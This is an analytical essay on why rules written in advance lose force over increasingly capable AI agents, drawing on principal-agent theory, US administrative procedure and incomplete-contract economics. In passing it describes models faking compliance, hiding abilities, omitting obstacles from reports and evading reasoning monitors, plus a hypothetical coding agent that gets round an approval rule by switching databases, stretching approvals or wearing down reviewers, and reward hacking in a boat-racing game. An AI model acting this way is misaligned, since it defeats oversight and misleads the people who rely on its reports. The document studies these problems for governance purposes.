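# Why procedural constraints erode as AI agents outstrip their designers

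## Controlling an expert by rules written in advance

A procedural constraint is a rule, fixed before work begins, that sets which steps someone must take or which actions they may choose. Owners, managers and legislatures have long used such rules to control experts whose work they cannot follow in detail. Companies now apply the same method to AI agents. These are systems, usually built on a large language model, that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The method's known weakness is that the writer must anticipate the situations in which the rules will apply, and an agent more capable than the writer may end up in situations the writer never considered. How much this matters depends on several separate claims that people often treat as one.

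### Delegating to someone who knows more

Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, writes that managers ordinarily delegate because their time, attention and expertise are limited and a capable subordinate may know more about the task. Economists study this arrangement as a principal-agent problem. In the definition given by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 article on the control of US government agencies, one person (the principal) arranges for another (the agent) to do something that benefits the principal but burdens the agent. The principal cannot enforce the agent's promise to act in the principal's interest both perfectly and at no cost. With AI systems the principal is the designer, the person or organisation that writes the agent's procedures. The agent may be a person, an office or an AI system.

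A family firm might hire an investment manager to look after its cash reserves. She can judge whether a bond is sound, but the owners cannot. If she earns commission on each trade, she has a reason to trade more than the firm needs. This example comes up in the discussion of *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a LessWrong post. In a second case, a software company gives a coding agent a copy of its code, a terminal and a login to its servers, and asks it to find out why payments have become slow and fix the fault.

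The coding agent earns no commission. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite controlled experiments in which models hid their abilities or faked compliance. A more common problem is that developers may have trained the agent on an imperfect objective, or the request may have left out something the company took for granted.

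In either case the designer suffers agency loss, the difference between what the designer wanted and what delegation delivers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. The miner has a two-in-three chance of a find worth $2,000 if he works hard and a one-in-three chance if he shirks; otherwise the find is worth $500. If his pay doesn't depend on the result, the miner shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000 instead of $1,500. By their figures, a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find gets the miner to work hard and leaves the owner with an expected $1,433, which reduces the agency loss from $500 to about $67.

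That remedy works because anyone can weigh gold. The family firm has no equally simple test for a portfolio, since a good year may come from skill, luck or risks that have not yet gone wrong. Kolt (2026), in a law review article, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Designers still delegate, because they want what the agent can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it. Trusting an agent with any problem at all requires near-perfect alignment. For a particular kind of problem, though, more accurate beliefs or a wider range of actions can make delegation rational even when the values match poorly.

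### Watching the work or prescribing the steps

Monitoring means checking an agent's work as it happens or afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues separate checks on the outcome, such as whether payments sped up, from checks on the process, which track intermediate states, resources and methods. Both can be hard for a designer who knows less than the agent. For example, the owners who read the investment manager's notes still have to decide whether her reasons are good.

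Process checks also take time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that human reviewers become a bottleneck, because they find it harder to catch errors when they have to follow long records of agents' reasoning and switch between them. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. A researcher running sixteen agents is unlikely to read all their logs closely.

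Relying on the agent's own account is easier but less safe. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety documentation for two new models. Both were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and one was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi reads the documentation as showing that, at least for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

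Checking that a procedure was followed takes less expertise than judging the result, and a computer can often do it. The owners can see whether a form has a second signature, or whether a bond was on the approved list, without knowing whether the trade was wise. The software company can set its systems to refuse any change that lacks a passing test run or a reviewer's approval. McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators use administrative procedure in much the same way, to steer agencies without following everything they do.

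A signature shows only that someone signed. It takes an expert to judge whether the signatory understood the trade or whether the tests covered the fault. The designer is betting that work which follows the steps will also turn out well. An approval rule combines procedure with monitoring. The procedure sets when someone must review the work, but the review itself is monitoring and has all the same difficulties.

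### Steps, limits and aims

Designers give agents three kinds of instruction. Required steps and limits on actions are procedural constraints; instructions about aims are not.

| Kind of instruction | Investment manager | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | Consult a partner and record the reason before buying | Run the tests, log each command, get approval before changing the live payment database |
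| Limit on actions | Buy only bonds on the approved list, and at most $50,000 of any one | Read customer records but never alter them; spend at most $200 on computing |
| Instruction about aims | Keep the reserves safe | Keep the code easy to maintain |

An instruction such as "keep the reserves safe" still leaves the expert manager to judge what safety requires. The owners need similar judgement to tell whether she complied.

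Limits on actions define a permitted set, the list or range of actions the designer allows. Often several parties decide what the set contains, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the result as an overlap. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the sets of behaviour that each party permits, the agent may do only what lies in B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ …, so any one party can forbid an action. For example, if a software company allows work on its live server but the bank that handles its payments does not, the agent may not work on that server. An agent that passes work to another agent can pass on no more authority than it holds. Preferences, by contrast, can conflict without either being absolute, and somebody has to set an explicit rule for settling the conflict.

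*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" of actions that pass four tests, covering the meaning of the task, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's authority. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter upward or abstain outside it. Because many of these tests depend on interpreting ordinary language, the paper also defines a version in which the agent acts only if the probability of passing all four reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Even a limit on actions can leave a good deal to the agent's interpretation if it is worded like a ban on "material changes" rather than a spending cap.

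### Agents in late 2026

The longer an agent works without review, and the more it can access in that time, the more its overseers have to rely on procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. In March, METR staff member Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert roughly five hours. The estimate for its successor, released two and a half months later, was about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

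The figures are lower for real work. According to OpenAI data reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. People had to correct mistakes in some work that had looked complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task agents can manage in practice, and that the gap is growing.

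Even by the lower figures, agents work for hours with real tools. Tomašev and colleagues list executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation as actions that are hard to undo. For high-stakes work, they recommend permissions that expire when the task ends and, where appropriate, human approval.

The capability gap, the extent to which an agent can find, predict and do things its designer cannot, is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. A coding agent may therefore be able to find more ways into a server than its designer can, but be worse at judging which to use.

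### Five premises

The argument that procedures cannot hold a more capable agent rests on five premises:

1. A procedure guides only the cases its terms reach.
2. A more capable agent meets or creates more cases outside those terms.
3. In those cases its choices can depart from what the designer meant.
4. Designers cannot repair the gaps fast enough.
5. Those who keep tight constraints pay for it and are under pressure to loosen them.

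The opening premise is nearly a truism, though economists who study incomplete contracts have written a lot about why the terms never cover every case. A thought experiment from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, illustrates the next three. Programmers build an AI to make people happy. As it grows more capable, it considers giving them heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign. Each ban removes one option, and the AI moves to the nearest one that serves the same goal without triggering the ban. Each time its options expand, the programmers need to add another patch.

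Arbital says this argument applies when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square holds because anyone can check the other eight squares. The argument therefore has little force against a procedure for a small, closed task. It applies to the coding agent because a modern server allows too many actions to list.

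Two readers accept the story but dispute its conclusion. One, responding to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, objects that people who patch today's systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches, or to fix the model itself. The other, commenting on the Arbital article, thinks that any design of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looks doomed anyway, so sensible researchers will build something else. The second objection concerns the agent's departure from what the designer meant. An investment manager with sound judgement and no commission would probably do something reasonable when the rules ran out. Greater capability makes a gap in the rules harmful only if the agent also wants something different or has misunderstood the task.

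*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) observes that theories of delegation generally assume an organisation can revise the boundaries it sets. Revising them in time becomes harder if each generation of agents arrives sooner than the last. A METR report of 5 November, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and AI help might also speed up revisions to the rules. Even a quick revision, however, does not undo harm already done, such as the deletion of a database.

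Rules would make an agent less useful even if they had no gaps. A list of permitted actions forbids anything its author forgot to include, which is why Arbital recommends such lists over lists of banned actions. But under such a list, the family firm's manager has to pass up a sound bond because nobody added it, and the coding agent stops to ask about a harmless command. Designers delegate partly because the agent can consider more options than they can, so a tight list removes some of the benefit of delegating.

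### Gaps, reinterpretation and relaxation

A constraint erodes when it loses its effect, which happens in three ways. Suppose the software company requires approval before any change to the live payment database.

A rule may not cover every case that arises. The coding agent leaves the database alone but points the payment service to a different database by editing a setting, which no rule covers.

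Reinterpretation occurs when a rule covers the case but the agent reads it differently than its author intended. If the rule requires approval for a change, the agent might count last week's approval of a similar change, or accept approval from another AI agent when the company meant a human engineer. The agent may be trying to evade the rule, or it may have understood it differently.

Owners sometimes relax the rules deliberately. The engineers might switch the agent to automatic approval after its fortieth approval request of the day, or the family might double its manager's spending limit because she has had to pass up good purchases.

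Erosion of a constraint differs from a plain breach. An agent that knows it needs approval and steals an engineer's password to bypass it has broken a rule whose meaning nobody disputes, and the company can respond with stronger access controls. Erosion is harder to notice because the log may show that the agent completed every required step and stayed within every limit. The procedure was attractive because the company could check whether the agent did what the rule required, but the agent can pass that check even when the constraint no longer serves its purpose.

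## What government agencies show about binding experts by procedure

When the US Congress passes a law on air pollution or doctors' fees, it leaves most of the detail to an agency whose staff know far more about the subject than most legislators do. The agency fills in the detail by making rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow, 1994) explains that the agency must publish a notice of the proposed rule, let anyone comment in writing, state the rule's basis and purpose, and wait thirty days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. These steps don't determine what the agency decides.

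McCubbins and colleagues think the procedural steps nevertheless influence the decision. In a 1987 article, they proposed that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of policy. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of graduate students' notes, quotes their explanation of how this works. Procedures make agencies gather and publish politically useful information, shift some of the burden of enforcement to constituents and courts, and make it harder for an agency to adopt a policy that those constituents oppose. The 1989 article adds a reason why politicians need such controls even though they could pass a new law each time an agency went wrong.

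### Why a new law may not restore the old policy

Suppose a law on emissions needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President. On a scale of strictness, the House wants 10, the Senate 6 and the President 2, and they settle on 6. If the agency then enforces 8, the Senate and the President cannot restore 6, because the House prefers 8 and will refuse. If the agency enforces 14, all three want a correction, but the House will accept nothing below 6, because 6 is as far from its ideal as 14 is. The new law will therefore fall between 6 and 10, and it will be 6 only if the House gains nothing from the bargain.

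This simplifies the model McCubbins and colleagues use to show that even perfect monitoring would not let the politicians recover their original agreement. By changing the policy in force, the agency changes what each of them will vote for. It can also choose which politician to please, which gives it leverage over all of them. The result strictly holds only if the politicians and the agency interact once, because repeated interaction allows more complicated outcomes. Still, it gives politicians a reason to constrain the agency before it acts.

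### Controlling decisions that nobody has foreseen

Politicians can constrain an agency most directly by writing the outcome they want into law. McCubbins and colleagues consider this the best solution where politicians can say clearly what they want. Often they can't, because the right policy depends on specialist information or on knowledge that keeps changing. Even then, they can decide who takes part in the agency's decision, what evidence it requires and how long it takes.

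Under formal rulemaking, the most demanding procedure, an agency must first announce that it is considering a change and ask for views. Often it must then publish a provisional rule and ask for views again. Next it holds a trial-like hearing where interested parties testify and cross-examine witnesses. It can issue the rule only after the hearing, with a record of substantial evidence for it and reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A court can easily reverse the officials' decision if they made up their minds before the hearing.

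The announcement acts as what political scientists call a fire alarm. Companies or campaigners who stand to lose from the change complain to their representatives, so the representatives do not have to watch the agency themselves. The delay gives them time to act while the old policy is still in force and before the new one has gained supporters. They might, for example, use a budget bill to forbid the agency to spend money on the case.

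Rules of evidence affect the outcome too. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas the government has to prove that a chemical is dangerous before banning it. The rule for chemicals helps chemical companies against environmentalists, although no legislator has expressed a view on any particular chemical. Elaborate hearings tend to help established industries, which have the information and can afford the lawyers. Funding poorly organised groups to take part helps the industries' opponents. McCubbins and colleagues call this use of procedure to favour particular groups "stacking the deck".

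None of this requires legislators to predict what the agency will face. They may not know which outcome they will want in ten years, but they know which groups' interests ought to count. As those groups change their minds, the agency's decisions should change too, without a new law. This qualifies the premise that a procedure guides only the cases its terms cover. An instruction to notify certain people and wait is broad enough that it can cover a decision its author never imagined.

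The scheme works only if the people affected hear about a proposal, understand what it would do to them and have a politician who will listen. Courts must also be able to strike down a decision, and the agency must move slowly enough for all this to happen before it acts.

### The Clean Air Act

The main case in the 1989 article concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1970 Congress gave the new agency power to set national air quality standards. The EPA decided that states could let air that was cleaner than the standards get dirtier, up to the national limit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to reject any state plan that failed to prevent clean air from deteriorating. The EPA responded in 1974 with regulations sorting clean areas into three classes, ranging from places where practically any change counted as significant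 to places where the air could worsen to the national limit.

McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had never intended such a policy. Yet after five years of debate, the amendments of 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's regulations. In their view, the House had gained from the court's decision and so had no reason to undo it. Strict rules for clean areas discouraged industry from moving there, which protected older factories in the Northeast and Midwest. By 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the responsible House committee came from those regions.

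Much of the fight then moved to procedure. The House wanted the EPA to support its rules with "substantial evidence", allow cross-examination at hearings and accept a veto by either chamber of Congress. None of these demands survived negotiation with the Senate, but the EPA had to keep a fuller written record and explain any important departure from its scientific reviewers' advice. Senators from states with a lot of clean air tried to suspend the new policy until a commission had studied it, and lost one such vote by 63 to 31.

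Car warranties provoked a similar dispute. Independent mechanics feared that long warranties on exhaust controls would send their customers to authorised dealers. The House proposed an eighteen-month warranty, which the EPA could extend only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had already warned that long warranties might harm competition, so this veto would have made an extension very unlikely. Congress chose two years and left the veto out.

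The record shows that legislators treat procedure as a way to get the policy they want. It is weaker evidence that procedure keeps an agency obedient, because a court made the unexpected change after an outsider used its right to sue. Asimow also cites work by the legal scholar Craig Oren that rejects this account of the Act's procedures. Congress usually says that extra steps will produce more carefully considered rules and does not mention protecting favoured groups.

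### Tighter control and less expertise

Even when procedures steer an agency, they may stop it from using what it knows. The political scientist Kathleen Bawn modelled this trade-off in 1995. In her model, as Wikisum summarises it, legislators are uncertain what an agency will do and what effects a given policy will have. Procedures affect how much the agency listens to industry, legislative committees or its own professionals, and so which policy it will favour. Legislators cannot choose that policy exactly, but they can choose the average and the spread of the policies the agency might favour. Giving the agency more independence widens the spread but lets it bring more knowledge to the decision.

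A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the legislators' loss is the square of the distance between what they wanted and what they get, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The expected loss is then

b² + σ²(agency) + σ²(technical),

where b is the average difference between the agency's aim and theirs, σ²(agency) is the variance of the agency's aim, and σ²(technical) is the variance of the errors that come from not knowing a policy's effects. Let b be zero. If tight procedures give variances of 1 and 9, the loss is 10. Moderate independence might give 3 and 4, for a loss of 7, and full independence 9 and 1, for a loss of 10. Moderate independence is best.

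Now suppose the subject becomes harder for legislators to understand, so that the technical variance rises to 25 under tight procedures and 12 under moderate ones but stays at 1 under full independence. The losses become 26, 15 and 10, so full independence is best. A wider capability gap can therefore lead a sensible designer to loosen control even though the agent is no more trustworthy than before.

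Evidence from US states fits this pattern. Boushey and McGrath (2016) studied state regulations from 1990 to 2010 and found that as legislators' policy expertise declined, agencies took a larger part in defining problems and devising solutions. Legislators kept the formal authority to decide but lost some of the real authority that comes from knowledge. The gap in expertise widened here because legislators became less expert, whereas with AI it widens mainly because the agents become more capable.

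An overseer who cannot judge an expert's work directly may judge it by the effort they can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that can improve a regulation through effort a court can see, such as compiling a detailed record, and through effort it cannot see, such as informal analysis. The court can only accept or reject the regulation, and has to infer its quality from the visible effort. The agency therefore puts too much effort into the record and too little into informal analysis.

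Such oversight can still be worthwhile if the agency's main fault is laziness, because the agency has to do more work to get its regulation approved. If the main fault is that the agency pursues the wrong goals, oversight helps society only when it deters the agency from regulating at all. In that case, society would do at least as well either by scrapping the oversight or by banning the regulation. The model assumes that the agency and the court share basic values such as health and efficiency, and it fits less well where the court finds the agency's goals objectionable. Even so, it suggests that a required test run will do more to correct a careless coding agent than one with the wrong objective.

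### Tests of the theory

If legislators can use procedures to favour certain groups, an agency should respond most to the groups that the law was meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) tested this on a reform of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. According to *Medicare Physician Payments* (1999), a report to Congress, the programme began in 1992 to pay doctors from a fee schedule covering more than 7,000 medical procedures. The schedule based payment on the resources each procedure used instead of on what doctors charged. The agency in charge had published its proposal for public comment in July 1991 and its final rule that November.

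Balla found that the agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the intended beneficiaries of the reform. He cautions that Congress may still have influenced the agency a good deal. His evidence, which comes from one reform, suggests that any such influence did not come through notice and comment.

Asimow had already given a reason to expect something like this. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, including people who opposed the original law, and the best-organised groups tend to benefit. When one of them raises the alarm, the politicians now in office respond, and they may not want what the original coalition wanted. McCubbins and colleagues partly answer this, since they expect policy to change as the favoured groups change their views or fade away, but that would not explain why an agency listened more to a reform's losers than to its beneficiaries.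 Asimow accepts that Congress sometimes adds special procedures that favour particular groups, but he doubts that the basic procedure does.

Some procedures require an agency to analyse its own proposals. Woods (2018), in *Regulatory Analysis Procedures and Political Influence on Bureaucratic Policymaking*, used a survey of state administrators to examine three of these: cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Where states required such analysis, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules, and the association was strongest for cost-benefit analysis. The survey measures only what administrators believe, and states that require analysis may differ from others in ways the study did not account for. But the finding makes sense if the agency's experts write the analysis and politicians struggle to challenge it.

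Procedures that notify the public and give it access seem to work differently. Woods, in *Promoting Participation*, found that they were associated with greater perceived influence for a wide variety of people and groups outside the agency. A company may therefore gain less control by requiring a coding agent to write its own risk assessment than by requiring it to show the planned change to the bank's engineers.

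Outsiders also need someone who can act on their complaints. In a separate study, Boushey and McGrath examined more than 150,000 state rules proposed or adopted between 1994 and 2010. They found that agencies made more rules under divided government, when opposing parties share power. The increase was sharpest in states whose legislatures could not veto regulations.

### How agencies avoid costly procedures

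Asimow worries mainly about the cost of rulemaking. He cites a former EPA general counsel's estimate that a single rule took about two years and $2 million, even when the agency hurried and before any court challenge. An agency with a fixed budget responds by making fewer rules and looking for cheaper ways to get the same result. Lawyers call this the "ossification" of rulemaking.

Federal agencies can publish guidance on how they interpret their rules without going through the rulemaking procedure. California required its agencies to follow the full procedure for guidance too, and gave a separate office the power to reject it. According to Asimow, lawful guidance almost disappeared. Agencies wrote letters of advice to individual companies but never turned them into general statements. They briefed their staff orally, or announced that compliance with a guideline was "voluntary". Some published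 guidance without following the procedure and hoped nobody would notice, and many gave no guidance at all.

Only the unlawful guidance was a clear breach. Agencies that used letters and oral briefings left the procedure intact but moved their work outside it, much as the coding agent did by switching databases. A duty to notify and wait can cover decisions that nobody foresaw, but only if the agent cannot recast a decision as something else.

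At the symposium where Asimow presented his criticism, Noll replied that he and his co-authors had never been indifferent to the cost of regulation. They had indeed written about how sanctions such as long congressional investigations damage an agency's work. Asimow still found little in their writing about the conflict between keeping costs down and adding more alarms. He preferred the basic 1946 procedure and lighter review by the courts.

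### Delay, outsiders and reversal with AI agents

A software company could copy much of this system by requiring its coding agent to post every proposed change to the payment system, attach the test results and wait a day for objections. The company could enforce its procedure more directly than Congress can, because its servers can block a change that skips a step, whereas an agency can issue an unlawful rule that someone must then challenge in court.

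A single owner also doesn't need a coalition to reverse what an agent has done. If the agent alters the database, a company with a backup can restore the old version without asking anyone who prefers the new one. If several parties must agree on the repair, such as the company and its bank, they face the same difficulty that Congress did. Even an owner with full authority cannot recall an email already sent to customers.

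Delay is harder to preserve with AI agents. Agencies are slow partly because hearings and written records take so much staff time, but a coding agent can write a long justification in minutes, so requiring paperwork hardly slows it down. The company has to impose a wait separately, and then it loses some of the speed that made the agent worth using. Even a one-day wait is expensive while payments are failing.

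Informed outsiders may be even harder to find. The independent mechanics understood what a long warranty would do to their business and had years to complain about it. The bank's customers will probably never see a proposed change to a payment setting, and few could tell what it would do. The bank's engineers could tell, but they would struggle to read hundreds of proposals a day. Another AI system could read them all, but it has no business of its own to lose, so whether it objects to the right changes depends on how its developers built and trained it.

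The threat of reversal also deters an AI agent much less than it deters a government agency. An agency that has spent two years on a rule has good reason to avoid having a court strike it down, whereas a coding agent whose proposal fails review can write another in a minute. It can keep submitting proposals until the reviewer approves one or runs out of time to read them properly.

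## Why no designer writes a complete procedure

Even legislatures that take great care over procedure leave much of an agency's job undefined. In *Incomplete Contracts*, an economics survey, Tirole (1999) gives the example of public utility commissions, which must set "just and reasonable" rates for electricity. Such mandates don't mention the many circumstances that might make one rate better than another. Private contracts are often just as vague. Economists have spent decades asking why people who would gain from precise terms leave them out, and most of their answers apply to anyone who writes rules for an expert.

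Their benchmark is the complete contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the action and reward for every contingency, meaning every situation that may arise during the work and affect what the right action is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example of a contract that only looks complete, in which a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract mentions neither case.

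A complete procedure for the software company's coding agent would have to specify what to do if the bank's system is down, if the backup is corrupt, if the repair would delay refunds, and if all three happen at once.

### Why contracts leave things out

People drafting a contract often don't think of something that turns out to matter. Economists call this bounded rationality, meaning that people have too little time, attention and imagination to work through every possible future. The owners of the family firm may list the bonds their manager can buy without considering that the market might close for a week.

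The parties may also decide that more thought isn't worth the cost. A lawyer will charge for a clause about closed markets even though it will probably never apply. Longer contracts can also cost more to enforce, because they give the parties more to dispute and the court more chances to make a mistake.

Some terms are useless because no outsider can check them. The owners and the manager might both know that she bought a bond carelessly, but a judge would see only a bond that lost money. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. A clause that cut her pay for careless purchases would be very hard to enforce, and so would a clause the parties could not word clearly.

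People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or rely on a court or arbitrator to settle whatever comes up.

Finally, someone may gain from not raising an issue. If the manager asked for a clause about long illness, the owners might suspect she was already ill, so she doesn't ask. Even the party who lacks the information can benefit from not having it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) studied a firm's owner and manager who can renegotiate their contract, and found that both sometimes want to restrict what the owner can monitor.

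### From contracts to rewards and procedures

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behaviour, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to every combination of situation and action. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want researchers to look for the best imperfect reward.

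The first two columns below follow their comparison. The third adds examples from written procedures.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in reward design | Example in a written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| People can't think of every contingency | The reward ignores harmful side effects | No rule covers pointing the payment service at another database |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | The company writes rules only for its ten commonest faults |
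| An enforcer can't describe or verify a term | Nobody knows how to train a system on such a reward | The server can't tell whether a change is "material" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to adjust the reward | The company reviews its rules every month |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party will complete the reward | An engineer decides cases that the rules leave open |
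| Someone gains from an omission | Designers withhold information, or the system protects its current reward | The agent doesn't report a way around a rule |

The comparison is weakest in the last row, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. They may still withhold information from it, since some systems learn more general lessons when they can't tell which setting their training data came from. A more advanced system that expected its designers to rewrite its reward might also hide information from them to keep its current reward.

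Omissions have different effects in a reward function and a written procedure. A reward function scores every action, including those its designer never considered, so an omission leads to a wrong score, as when the boat earned points for circling. A procedure may not cover an action at all, and then the agent has to decide whether the action is allowed. The company can add a default such as "if no rule applies, ask first". That covers every case in theory, but the agent will ask more questions about harmless actions.

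A reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training, so changing it means training the agent again. A company can edit a procedure in a minute, without retraining, and can apply it to an agent that another firm trained. Because the company's servers can enforce only what they can check, such as a signature, the economists' original problem of verification fits procedures better than its counterpart in reward design does.

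### Paying for foresight

The parties to a contract partly choose how much foresight to put into it. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models a buyer and a seller who can sign a contract for a standard design, A. With some probability, another design, A′, would suit the buyer better, but neither party has thought of it. They know only that something may be wrong with A. Similarly, anyone can foresee that the price of oil might rise, but people still sign contracts without thinking about it.

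In the simplest version, only the buyer can investigate before signing. If A′ is the right design, the buyer finds it with probability b by spending T(b) on thinking. Each increase in b costs more than the one before, and no affordable amount of thought makes discovery certain. If the buyer finds nothing, the parties sign for A. If A turns out to be wrong after delivery, the buyer has to pay the seller to convert it. Tirole measures a contract's incompleteness by the probability that the parties will need to alter the design later. In this version, that probability is ρ(1 − b), provided the buyer reveals A′ after finding it.

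Suppose the wrong design would cost the buyer $10,000 in lost value, and converting it costs $2,000. Conversion gains the buyer and seller $8,000 together. If they split this equally, the buyer pays the seller $6,000, which covers $2,000 for the work and the seller's $4,000 share of the gain. Only the $2,000 is a loss to the pair, but the buyer also has a reason to spend money to avoid paying the other $4,000. The seller may offer a discount on A because they expect that payment, which weakens the buyer's incentive. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete, because people pay for foresight that only changes who gets the money.

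A company rarely bargains with its own coding agent, so this kind of waste matters less. The company still has to weigh the cost of more thought against the cost of repairs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its rules are wrong for a job, and that fixing the result would cost $50,000. An hour's thought that raises the chance of spotting the problem by one percentage point saves $100 on average (0.2 × 0.01 × $50,000). If an engineer's hour costs $150, the company does better to leave the rules as they are. The hour is worth far more if the mistake could destroy records that nobody can restore.

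Tirole also finds that contracts are less complete between parties who deal with each other repeatedly or belong to the same firm. A company that can rewrite its agent's rules later likewise has less reason to make them complete at the start. This works only if the agent can't do serious damage before the company revises the rules.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

An illustration original to this report shows how quickly situations can outnumber rules. Suppose each situation the coding agent may face is described by yes/no features, such as whether the database is live or whether customers are waiting. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, a rule that requires particular answers for k features covers 1/2ᵏ of all situations.

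With 1,000 rules that name ten features each, the company can cover at most 97.7% of situations (1,000/1,024), and only if no two rules overlap. If each rule names twenty features, 1,000 rules can cover at most about 0.1% (1,000/1,048,576), and covering every situation would take more than a million rules.

The company could keep the ten-feature rules, but they fit less well. If situations differ in twenty ways, each ten-feature rule gives one instruction for 1,024 different situations. If whether the agent should go ahead or wait depends on a feature the rule leaves out, such as whether a refund is in progress, the instruction is wrong in half of those situations.

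Some situations are more common than others. If 1,000 combinations account for 99% of a company's faults, then 1,000 narrow rules can handle nearly all of them. Some broad rules also work well, such as "Never delete customer records", which depends on a single feature and is right nearly every time. The number of combinations is a serious obstacle only where situations are spread fairly evenly across many of them and the details change what the agent should do.

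In this illustration, a rule that named all twenty features would at least be correct. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) describes a world in which adding features never helps. It starts with the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who said he might never manage to define hard-core pornography but added, "I know it when I see it." University departments similarly decide tenure case by case, although a written rule on which candidates deserve a permanent post would save them a great deal of committee work.

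In the model every situation has an endless list of yes/no features, and a contract can mention only a finite number of them. Two cautious people want to share a risk. One of them receives an income if an event Z happens, and the other receives it if Z doesn't. They know how likely Z is and will recognise it when they see it, but they can't define it in advance. For every set of situations A that a finite description can pick out, and that has a positive probability,

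μ(Z | A) = μ(Z),

where μ stands for probability. If Z happens 30% of the time overall, it also happens in 30% of the cases that fit any description they write. Naming more features therefore tells them nothing about who should pay whom, and the best finite contract is no contract at all. Z could come about if someone tossed a weighted coin for each situation separately, so that membership followed no pattern in the features. If harmful changes to a payment system were like this, a rule listing a hundred warning signs would catch them no better than a random check.

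The result relies on an unusual kind of probability. Al-Najjar and colleagues number the situations and define an event's probability as its long-run frequency along the list. Each situation then has probability zero, although together they have probability one. Standard probability theory rules this out for any numbered list, but the three economists prove that any model that produces their result needs something like it. Anderlini and Felli had found in 1994 that, with standard probabilities and a continuous range of situations, finite contracts can generally come as close to the ideal as the parties like. So the complete failure of rules is an extreme case. More often, a detailed rule would help but still leave exceptions that matter.

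### Filling in the details afterwards

A company may be able to judge a repair once the agent has proposed it, just as Stewart could judge a film once he had seen it. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) build on this idea to argue that unforeseen contingencies need not matter. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) restates their theorem informally. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they do no worse than if they could have described the physical circumstances in advance. The argument is that because people ultimately care about payoffs, they can agree beforehand on how payoffs should turn out and fill in the physical details later.

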